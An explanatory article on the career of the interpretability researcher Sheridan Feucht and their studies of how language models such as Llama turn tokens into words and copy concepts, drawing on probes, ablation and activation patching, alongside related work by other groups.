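# Sheridan Feucht and the study of tokens, words and concepts in language models

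## Who is Sheridan Feucht, and what are they trying to find out?

Sheridan Feucht (pronouns they/them) is a doctoral student in computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. They study how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get from fragments of text to words and their meanings. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list, and the splits often fall in odd places. The tokenizer for Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into _n, ort, he and astern (the underscore stands for a space). None of these pieces means "north" or "east", yet the model handles the word with little trouble. Feucht has studied how this happens since the first year of their doctorate. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a trained model's behavior by finding the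 parts inside the model that produce it.

### Education and career

Feucht graduated from Brown University with a BS in computer science in May 2023. They had already worked in several quite different laboratories, according to their 2024 curriculum vitae. At the University of Calgary, in 2018 and 2019, they simulated how genetic mutations spread through populations. At Brown they joined the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, where they developed a manual for marking up the grammar and argument structure of documents, then annotated texts written by people and by computers. That work led to a 2021 workshop paper with Babak Hemmatian and others. Feucht next worked with Seyed Ali Bahrainian and Carsten Eickhoff on NEWTS (2022), a collection of news articles for training and testing systems that write summaries on a chosen topic. They gathered human annotations of 3,000 articles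 for it.

From February 2022 to September 2023, Feucht worked with Ellie Pavlick in Brown's LUNAR Lab. Their main paper there, with Alexa Tartaglini as equal first author, was *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023). The network's task is to report whether two shapes in an image are the same. This is hard when the shapes never appeared in training, because a network that has only memorised particular shapes will fail. The team compared several types of image-recognition network, and Feucht also collected answers from people. The team found that some networks can learn the relation in a form that carries over to new shapes.

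Feucht began a doctorate in autumn 2023 at Northeastern's Khoury College of Computer Sciences, where they were a Khoury Distinguished Fellow. (The year is inferred from a January 2026 talk, *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, in which Feucht introduced themself as a third-year student.) Feucht's advisers are Byron Wallace and David Bau. Wallace works on language processing, often for medicine. Bau, a former Google engineer, studies where neural networks store facts and functions, and directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a $9 million project that lets researchers examine the insides of very large models. In early 2026 Feucht spent three months as a research fellow at Goodfire, an interpretability research company.

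### Papers, collaborators and funding

Most of Feucht's papers since 2023 come from Bau's group, and so do most of the co-authors.

- June 2024: Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, examined what a model retains about the separate tokens of a word once it reaches the last one. David Atkinson is another of Bau's doctoral students.
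- 2024: Feucht, Wallace and Bau presented *Inducing Induction in Llama via Linear Probe Interventions*, a workshop paper on provoking a model to copy.
- April 2025: Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated the components that copy text token by token from those that copy whole words. Eric Todd, also a student of Bau's, had earlier led work on how models represent tasks.
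- 2025: Rohit Gandikota, Feucht, Samuel Marks and Bau published *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, on removing a subject from a model. Gandikota is a doctoral student in the group; Marks was a postdoctoral fellow there and is now at Anthropic.
- 2025: Feucht, Wallace and Bau, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether one can add and subtract word meanings inside a model.
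- November 2025: Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models that gain nothing from repeating earlier text, a method they call Hapax. Kerem Şahin wrote a master's thesis on the subject; the last author, Chris Wendler, was then a postdoctoral fellow with Bau.
- May 2026: Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, worked out how a model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Tal Haklay, of the Technion in Israel, is equal first author.
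- May 2026: Usha Bhalla, Feucht and others wrote a post for Goodfire on whether sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features, can capture the curved shapes that related concepts form. The paper behind it appears to be *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026).

On their own publication page Feucht puts two of these first, *Token Erasure* and *The Dual-Route Model*.

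Both papers credit Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds a good deal of AI safety research, with support, and the first also credits the US National Science Foundation. Some of the experiments for both papers ran on computers of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. This support doesn't show what Feucht thinks about those risks, and the 2024 paper carries the usual notice that its opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the sponsors'.

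### Stated aims and public views

On their homepage, Feucht asks, "Do neural models 'understand' language like humans do?" In a Bluesky post, Feucht (2025) put it more bluntly: either models are "mindless token-shifters", or they build meaningful representations of language. The papers address narrower questions that experiments can settle, about what information is present at a given point inside a model and how the output changes when somebody alters it. The answers help with the larger question but don't resolve it, because people disagree about what understanding would require.

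In an April 2025 essay, *Solving Syllogisms is Not Intelligence*, Feucht argued that we overrate logical reasoning as a measure of intelligence. They wrote that, until recently, it had seemed almost obvious to them that a truly intelligent system would encode abstract notions such as same and different, which is what the 2023 paper had tested for.

The essay draws on interviews that the Soviet neuropsychologist A. R. Luria held in Uzbekistan in 1931. Luria told people that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Illiterate respondents seldom just answered "white". One 37-year-old villager had only ever seen a black bear, and said only someone who had been there could answer. Feucht then gives a puzzle whose logical conclusion educated readers also resist. If a student called Amy has an unfinished essay,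 she will study late at the library, and if the library is open, she will study late there. Amy has an unfinished essay. It follows logically that she will study late, but 62% of participants in a 1989 study by Byrne did not draw that conclusion. Feucht admits to being reluctant too, because the library might be shut.

I think the examples show only that failing at syllogisms is weaker evidence of lacking intelligence than it seems, for people and perhaps for machines. They give no reason to believe that a language model understands anything, and Feucht does not use them to argue that one does.

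Feucht's homepage, talk, essay and Bluesky posts up to July 2025 contain no statement on catastrophic AI risk or AI governance. The closest is a February 2025 comment on a study of how language models used in medicine pick up patients' race and gender. Feucht called racism and misogyny in medicine dangerous and wanted people to monitor model biases if clinics are going to use these systems.

Other interpretability researchers have been reconsidering what their work is for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was turning towards direct safety uses. Most of Feucht's papers are basic research by comparison, and Feucht takes no position in them on which kind of work should come first.

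### The working concepts, through one word

Developers fix a model's list of tokens before they train it. The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, without regard to meaning. Llama-2-7b has about 32,000 tokens and the later Llama-3-8b about 128,000. Even a capital letter can change how a word is split. In Llama-2-7b, "Hawaii" is two tokens and "hawaii" is four.

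The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer then revises (Llama-2-7b has 32 layers). The list at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. "Northeastern" is split into four tokens, so it has four hidden states after each layer. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the hidden states for _n contain no information from the tokens after it, and astern is the first position where the model can use all four tokens. This is why Feucht's experiments often look at the last token of a word.

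Attention heads do the moving between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and the weights add up to one. It then collects the hidden states in those proportions, transforms them and adds the result to the current hidden state. In symbols, a head's contribution at position *t* is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, h_s W_V W_O,$$

where $h_s$ is the hidden state at position *s*, $A_{t,s}$ is the weight on it, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. If a head at astern puts most of its weight on ort, it brings over information from ort. Each layer also contains neurons, simpler units that work on one position at a time.

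Researchers train linear probes to learn what a hidden state contains. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to produce a score for each possible answer. In the 2024 paper, Feucht and colleagues trained probes to predict nearby tokens. Given the hidden state at "astern", the probe for "one token back" should output "he", and the probe for "three back" should output "_n". If a probe succeeds on fresh text, the hidden state contains the information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. A probe may also fail when the information is present but in a form too complicated for a linear classifier.

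To learn what a model uses, researchers need to interfere with it. One method is ablation, which disables a component to see what the model can no longer do. In the 2025 paper, Feucht and colleagues replaced the output of chosen heads with their average output over 1,024 random documents. If a model could copy "northeastern" before this and cannot afterwards, the heads mattered for copying. If nothing changes, the result is less conclusive, because other heads may be able to do the same job.

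Activation patching instead adds something to a run. Feucht explains it in the January 2026 talk with the word "cardinals"; the example here uses "northeastern". The first text contains the word, later repeats the phrase leading up to it, and stops just before the word is due again. The model gives _n a high probability at that point. The second text has the same ending but doesn't contain "northeastern", and the model gives _n a low probability. Researchers run the first text and save what one head produces at the final position. They then run the second text with the saved output in place of that head's own, and measure whether _n has become more likely. Repeating this for every head, over many texts, ranks the heads by how much each one contributes to copying.

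The last term is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "up: down, left: right, northeastern:", a capable model will continue with "southwestern". Şahin and colleagues distinguish tasks like this, where the model must supply an answer that isn't in the prompt, from tasks where it only has to find the answer in the prompt and copy it.

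### The tools at work on months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* uses nearly all of these methods on one small problem. Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. Earlier researchers had found that hidden states for the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and likewise for weekdays, so a natural guess would have been that the model moves halfway round the circle instead.

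The best evidence comes from patching between different kinds of question. The team took the part of the hidden state that carries the result of "6+8=" and put it into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". This worked at least 40% of the time across months, weekdays and hours. In the opposite direction, patching from the August question into an ordinary sum made the model output 14. For months, such patches gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases (counting some odd results that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114) and never gave the name of a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September but produced different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped the count round the year at this stage. Even where the model got the month wrong, as with twenty months after October, the patch recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those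 cases the model had added correctly but made a mistake converting the sum back to a month.

The team then traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Setting their output to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers, and each group in effect computes the remainder when the sum is divided by the length of its cycle. For a sum of 14, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. Together, the remainders from all the groups identify the sum.

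A further test, which the patching results do not depend on, is less convincing. The researchers trained probes on ordinary addition and used them to set the model's internal sum to a chosen value, which shifted its answers about months, weekdays and hours. But they had to push at ten times the natural strength, and they concede that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a popular account of the work, says in its main text that "the proof is in the steering" but acknowledges in a footnote that the story is incomplete for this reason.

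These findings cover one model and three kinds of cycle, with questions that only count forwards. How Llama gets from 14 to February is still unexplained. Its hidden states do contain a circle of months, and a similar circle appears at the end of the question in layers 22 to 25, but only after the addition has taken place. Anyone who looked only at the shape of the hidden states would have guessed the wrong method.

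## How does a language model turn several tokens into one word?

Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "patrolling" into two tokens, "pat" and "rolling", which give no clue to what a patrol is. It splits "northeastern" into four tokens that are just as unhelpful. Phrases made of ordinary words can pose the same problem, since the meanings of "Neil Young" and "break a leg" can't be worked out from the individual words. Each of these examples is a lexical item, which is a word, name or fixed phrase that works as one unit of meaning. People have to learn such items whole. Feucht and colleagues argue that a language model must also store them somehow, and they hypothesise that training gives it an implicit vocabulary, a set of lexical items beyond its fixed list of tokens. Researchers call the step from tokens to these larger units detokenization.

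Earlier work had shown signs of such a step. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic found neurons in early layers that respond to the last tokens of multi-token words, of famous people's names and of commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

### Facts about a name gather at its last token

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran each of 1,000 factual statements through the model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the normal run. Restoring the layer 15 hidden state at the subject's last token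 ("le" in "Space Needle") recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came through the feed-forward layers, and little of it through attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, translated hidden states of GPT-2 and GPT-J into lists of the tokens they most resemble. At the end of "Iron Man", the list for GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the higher layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens listed at a subject's last position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, far more than at other positions. Geva and colleagues call this build-up of related information subject enrichment, and found that early feed-forward layers do most of it.

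Feucht and colleagues suggest a simple reason for the location. A model that reads from left to right can't tell at "Space" whether "Needle", "Jam" or "Station" comes next, so it has to wait. That may not be the whole explanation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same concentration at the last subject token in four masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks and can usually look at the words on both sides. (Last tokens matter again in Feucht's work on copying, where Feucht and colleagues describe "concept induction heads" that attend to the ends of words.)

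### What the probes lost

If the last token of a name carries so much information about it, its hidden state might also contain the name's other tokens. For example, the hidden state at "Wars" might contain "Star". To test this, Feucht and colleagues trained five probes at every layer, one each for the current token, the next token and the three previous tokens. Including probes on the input to the first layer and on the final output, they trained 170 probes for Llama-2-7b and 170 for Llama-3-8b. They used 428,000 tokens of training text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code.

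They then tested the probes on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that Meng and colleagues built. They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b, to limit the test to subjects the model had learned about.

Contrary to their expectations, Feucht and colleagues found that by around layer 10, the probes' accuracy at the last token of a subject had dropped sharply, both for the previous tokens and for the current one. At "Wars", for example, the probes could no longer reliably recover "Star", or even "Wars" itself. The researchers call this token erasure.

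Even on ordinary text from the Pile, the probes gradually got worse at recovering the current and previous tokens as they got better at predicting the next one. But the sharp drop appeared only at certain positions. When a subject was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it nearly every time. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the first and middle tokens of longer subjects. One passage says the drop is less drastic there, and another says there is no significant drop.

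Multi-token words showed the same pattern. The team took 500 Wikipedia articles, about 256,000 tokens, and counted any text between two spaces as a word, a crude rule that can leave a comma attached. They also used spaCy, a program that marks names in text, on the same articles and found erasure at the ends of the names. So CounterFact's short, formulaic prompts can't be the cause of the erasure.

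Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt another possible cause, that the probes were bad at names because they had seen few of them in training. First, probes with that weakness should also fail on the first and middle tokens of a name, but they did much better there. Second, subjects and other test sequences were about equally rare in the training text, with a median count of zero for both, and the effect remained after the team removed the few common ones.

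### Turning erasure into a score

The next step was to run the observation backwards: if lexical items show erasure, then perhaps a sequence that shows erasure is a lexical item. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[\,w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big]}{2n+1}.$$

The probe reads the hidden state at position $t$ and gives a probability to the true token $i$ places away. The term $\delta(t,i)$ is that probability at layer 1 minus the same probability at layer 9. The weight $w(t,i)$ is +1 if the token to be recovered lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before the start. The score averages the weighted drops, so it rises when tokens inside the sequence become harder to recover from the hidden state and falls when tokens before the start do.

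In the phrase "moved to Calgary", for example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into three tokens, Cal, g and ary, so there are seven terms. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Hidden state at | Token to recover | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | + | 0.80 |
| ary | g | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | + | 0.70 |
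| ary | Cal | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | + | 0.60 |
| g | Cal | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | + | 0.30 |
| g | to | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | − | −0.10 |
| Cal | to | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | − | −0.05 |
| Cal | moved | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 | − | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 2.30, and dividing by seven gives a score of about 0.33. The last row raises the score because the probe became slightly better at recovering "moved", which lies outside the word. If we cut the word in the wrong place and score only "g" and "ary", the same numbers give a score of 0.10, because "Cal" is now outside the sequence and its two drops lower the score.

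To divide up a document, the algorithm scores every possible token sequence and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then works down the list, accepting each sequence that doesn't overlap with one it has already accepted, until the segments cover the text. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.582 and "twists" 0.555, while the meaningless ", and fast whole" scored 0.016. To list a model's vocabulary, the team segmented many documents and averaged the scores for each multi-token sequence that appeared more than once.

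### How good is the list?

From 500 Wikipedia articles, this procedure recovered 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 30.6% were multi-token words and 14.3% were named entities, or 44.9% in all. The high-scoring sequences include "intermittently", "North Dakota" and "Mediterranean", but also fragments such as "enn State" and "Eurocop". Recall was very poor, as the list contained only about 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles and about the same share of the named entities. This is presumably due in part to the rule that a sequence must appear more than once. The paper doesn't compare the 44.9% with the result for randomly chosen segments, so it is hard to know how good it is.

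The choice of layer 9 also matters more than the paper suggests. When Feucht and colleagues tried layers 5, 13, 17 and 21 instead, recall was only 0.2% to 0.3% at each. Precision was similar, and they describe the later layers as roughly equivalent.

For Llama-3-8b, the same articles produced 892 sequences, and only about 5% were multi-token words or names. Feucht and colleagues point out that this model has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so more words are already single tokens, and the remaining sequences tend to be phrases such as "gold medalists" or pieces of code. This is a plausible explanation for some of the list, but not for "game goes in extra time, if the scored", which looks like boilerplate from football pages. The paper raises the possibility that the score tracks how often a sequence occurs in the training data. If so, common text could score highly whether or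 not it forms a unit of meaning.

There is no true list of a model's lexical items, so nobody can say which of the odd entries are mistakes. Ordinary words and names serve as a substitute for that list, but a model might well group tokens in ways that a dictionary doesn't.

### Is the information really gone?

Feucht and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and their conference poster describes a "possible" footprint of word formation. This caution is justified because they observed hidden states without changing anything in the model, so the experiments can't show that erasure helps form words or that forming words causes erasure. The model may instead erase token information to make room for predicting what follows a finished name. Single-token subjects are evidence against this explanation, though not conclusive, because they also finish a name but their hidden states retain information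 about the previous token.

The probes also cannot establish that token information is literally erased. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost any weights that normal training could produce, two different texts never give exactly the same final hidden state at their last token. They found no such pair in billions of comparisons across six models. In principle, then, the final hidden state of a text ending in "Star Wars" still identifies "Star". However, their recovery algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from a single one to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the input text as uniquely determined for GPT-2, but difficult to compute.

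A linear probe can miss information that is still present in a hidden state. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) gave six models one-token words and used linear regression to predict each word's length from its hidden state. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end. Since the models could carry the length forward only through the hidden states at that one position, the middle layers must still have encoded it in a form that the regression couldn't read.

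### Recovering whole words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the whole word, whereas Feucht and colleagues had studied how its tokens disappear. In one experiment, Kaplan's team asked Llama-2-7b to repeat a word twice, but in place of the word they inserted only the hidden state from its last token. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct multi-token word in 64% of cases, although it had not been trained on such inputs. For 22.6% of the words, hidden states from every layer failed, which may mean that the model's implicit vocabulary doesn't include those words.

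This helps explain erasure. In the same layers where the probes can no longer recover the earlier tokens, the model can often still write those tokens out. The most likely explanation is that the hidden state now identifies the word as a whole, and the model can spell the word from there. A direct test would check whether the words with high erasure scores are also the ones the model can repeat. Names may be preserved in a similar way. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes Entity Lens, a method by Morand and others that reconstructs multi-token names from a model's representations of them.

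Kaplan and colleagues also intervened in the model, splitting one-token words such as "eating" into two tokens and removing the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random outputs made little difference. They then split country names and asked for the capitals. Accuracy was 88% without removals, 74% after random removals and 41% after removing the outputs that carried the country's name. So the model needs these outputs to use the word, which the erasure experiments could not establish.

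### Newer evidence, and a dispute about the vocabulary

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, considered most of the earlier evidence, including Feucht's, too coarse or merely correlational. They used activation patching on pairs of artificially split words. For example, Llama-2-7b recognises "poor" from the tokens "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". When they took the attention output at the token "or" in "poor" and copied it to the same token in "error", in layer 1 (counting from zero), the model's later hidden state moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this one patch closed 53% of the gap. Patching ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" had about an eighth of the effect. The feed-forward layer then combines the incoming signal with the last token. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families.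 Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, had already used GPT-2's weights alone to trace part of the process in its first attention layer.

Their results also bear on what an implicit vocabulary would be. Kaplan and colleagues think that the feed-forward layers retrieve stored words as if from a dictionary, though they call it a "soft" lexicon. When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the feed-forward output from zero, the word emerged smoothly, with no threshold. They conclude that the model composes the word rather than retrieving it. But their method works only for words that also exist as a single token, because it needs that token's hidden state for comparison. It therefore leaves out "northeastern" and "Neil Young", and composition is least likely to be enough for names and idioms.

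The vocabulary also seems to contain parts of words. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the repetition test to newer models, chiefly Qwen3-30B-A3B, in fourteen languages. They found that models often assemble part of a word first. For example, when "Layla" is split into the tokens "L", "ay" and "la", the model forms "Lay" at the second token in the first layer and "Layla" at the third token in the fifth layer.

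None of these newer studies repeats Feucht's probes, and the results might differ between models. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, information about a word's form faded fastest in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, while Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse kept much more of it. Word length is not the same as token identity, but Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama models, which may be the family most likely to show erasure.

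## Do language models copy meanings as well as tokens?

Text often repeats itself. A novel that mentions the Dursleys once will mention them again, and a model can predict the second mention more easily if it can look back at the first. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described attention heads that do this in small models and called them induction heads.

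Two heads work together to copy a token. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, and that each word is one token. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the hidden state at "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to "Dursley", because it followed an earlier "Mrs", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including nonsense. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that continues a repeated sequence of random tokens in this way. Induction heads can also make predictions worse. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Potter" appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once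 their induction heads had formed.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, these heads formed abruptly, during the same short period when the model became much better at using earlier text. They described their evidence for large models as correlational.

Copying token by token doesn't help much with translation, though. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, the French for "potatoes" takes four tokens, starting with "p" and "ommes", while the English takes two, "pot" and "atoes". No French token corresponds to "pot", so a head that copies the next token has nothing suitable to copy.

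Olsson and colleagues had found a head that copied both tokens and meanings. It copied random sequences, and when the model translated between English, French and German, the head attended to the matching word in the other language. It didn't always directly raise the probability of the right translation, and they guessed that later layers completed the translation. They had no general method for separating heads that copy meanings from heads that copy tokens, which *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* set out to provide.

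### Two routes for reading

The paper's title comes from psychology. In the dual-route model of reading, a person can either sound a word out from its letters or recognise it whole and go straight to its meaning. Some of the evidence comes from people with brain injuries. In 1966 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who read CANARY aloud as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school", a condition psychologists now call deep dyslexia. He could still reach the meanings of words but could not read the individual letters. Other patients can read words only by sounding them out.

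Feucht and colleagues treat tokens as the counterpart of letters. If a model has separate routes for copying tokens and copying meanings, then damaging the token route should leave it able to translate but not to copy nonsense, and damaging the meaning route should leave it able to copy nonsense but not to translate.

### Finding heads that copy whole words

For example, the tokenizer splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens and a final "w". The second prompt has different tokens before the line break, so it contains nothing useful to copy. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt and patch it into the second. They then measure how much more likely "ax" becomes after the final "w". Both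 prompts already contain that "w", so copying only that token would not help predict "ax". A head that raises the probability of "ax" has probably copied information about the whole word.

The concept copying score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the average rise over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of 1,024 names from CounterFact:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{second prompt, with the head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{second prompt})\Big],$$

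where $c_2$ is the second token of the name. For the token copying score, Feucht and colleagues replaced the names with random tokens and measured the rise for the very next one.

The effects of single heads are tiny. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points, roughly ten times as much as the runner-up. A high score might also mean that a head copies several tokens at once without treating them as a word, so the team measured the effect on the second token of random sequences. In all four models tested, the largest effects for random sequences were at most a third of those for names. Heads with high concept scores did not tend to have high token scores in any of the models.

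Attention patterns provide a separate check on whether some heads copy meanings. Feucht's earlier work on token erasure, like several other studies, had suggested that a word's meaning gathers at its last token, so heads that copy meanings should attend there. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the word was about to be repeated, the top token heads attended to "window" and the top concept heads to "ane". Across the whole model, token copying scores correlated with attention to the next token (r = 0.63), and concept copying scores with attention to the last token of a name (r = 0.44). The correlations are moderate, and some heads do both. The third-ranked token head, for example, also attends to "ane".

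### What happens when one route fails

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top-ranked heads of each kind and gave the models word lists. A typical prompt lists ten French words, then their English translations in the same order, stopping just before the tenth. Other tasks replace translation with synonyms, antonyms, capitalisation or exact copying, and one involves copying nonsense made from random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts.

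Disabling token heads in Llama-2-7b destroyed its ability to copy nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms largely intact. Disabling concept heads impaired those three tasks but not exact copying. The model could still copy English words in both cases, as expected if either set of heads is enough. Because the two interventions impaired different tasks, the results can't be explained by one task being harder.

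The separation is weaker for words that are single tokens. Disabling concept heads harmed their translation less, perhaps because token heads can help when the whole word is one token. The separation also varies between models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also hurt the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for this. They note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

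Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have copied when 32 of its token heads, about 3% of all its heads, were disabled. Given a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, it changed "in many cases" to "many times", dropped "not without pleasure" and moved a phrase to the end, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

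This is the closest parallel to deep dyslexia, but the evidence consists of selected examples. The team chose 32 because it produced the effect without stopping copying altogether. The other three models failed to produce code equivalent to the original. Pythia's paraphrase of the Nabokov sentence lost much of the original meaning, and Llama-2-7b, given a list of words to copy, wrote sentences containing some of them.

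### A meaning without a language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should be usable in any language the model knows. To test this, Feucht and colleagues adapted an experiment by Clément Dumas and others. One prompt gives examples of translation from Spanish to Italian and ends with "niño" (child). Another gives examples from Japanese to Chinese and ends with a different word. When the team copied the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt into the second, Llama-2-7b wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the copying had changed the answer's meaning but not its language. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads.

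Something else must determine which language the model uses. In earlier work, Eric Todd and others had identified function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find them, researchers average a head's output over correct examples of a task, insert the average into a prompt with scrambled answers, and measure how much this restores the right answer. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but translated it into English instead of Russian.

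So translation seems to need both kinds of head, concept heads for the word and function vector heads for the task. But this division was clearer in some tests than in others. Patching function vector heads from the Spanish-Italian prompt into the Japanese-Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. Function vector heads worked best in the French-English patch, but concept heads worked least well there. The two groups also overlap, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept copying score is also the top function vector head.

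Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors, the summed outputs of such heads, carry the language and format of the examples as well as the task. They gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty", then added a function vector for antonyms. A vector taken from English examples made "sweet" much more likely. One from French examples made fragments of French words more likely instead, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. This agrees with Feucht's finding that function vector heads influence the language of the answer. The language signal may be imprecise, however, because vectors from Spanish examples pushed the model towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French ones. This might be why Feucht's team failed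 to get answers in Italian.

Opiełka and colleagues also built "concept vectors", but they use "concept" to mean a relation such as "opposite of", while Feucht uses it to mean the content of a word. They chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, even when the format changed. The resulting vectors favoured "sweet" in all three formats. But these heads were almost entirely different from the function vector heads, and patching did not identify them as causes of the model's performance.

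This is a warning for anyone who searches for abstract representations by patching, as Feucht's team did, because the heads that most affect the output aren't necessarily the most abstract ones. It doesn't overturn the team's result, since they later tested their heads across languages. But they didn't test whether the heads' outputs stay the same across formats such as multiple choice.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples?

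Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared token induction heads with function vector heads in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task and disabled one kind of head at a time. Disabling function vector heads hurt performance far more. Disabling induction heads also seemed to matter at first, but some of those heads also scored highly as function vector heads. When they left the top 2% of function vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters hurt performance about as little as disabling random heads.

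Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers to tasks, and found that induction heads matter more for the first measure and function vector heads for the second. Feucht and colleagues consider this consistent with their own work, since heads that copy verbatim are unlikely to help much when the answer isn't in the prompt.

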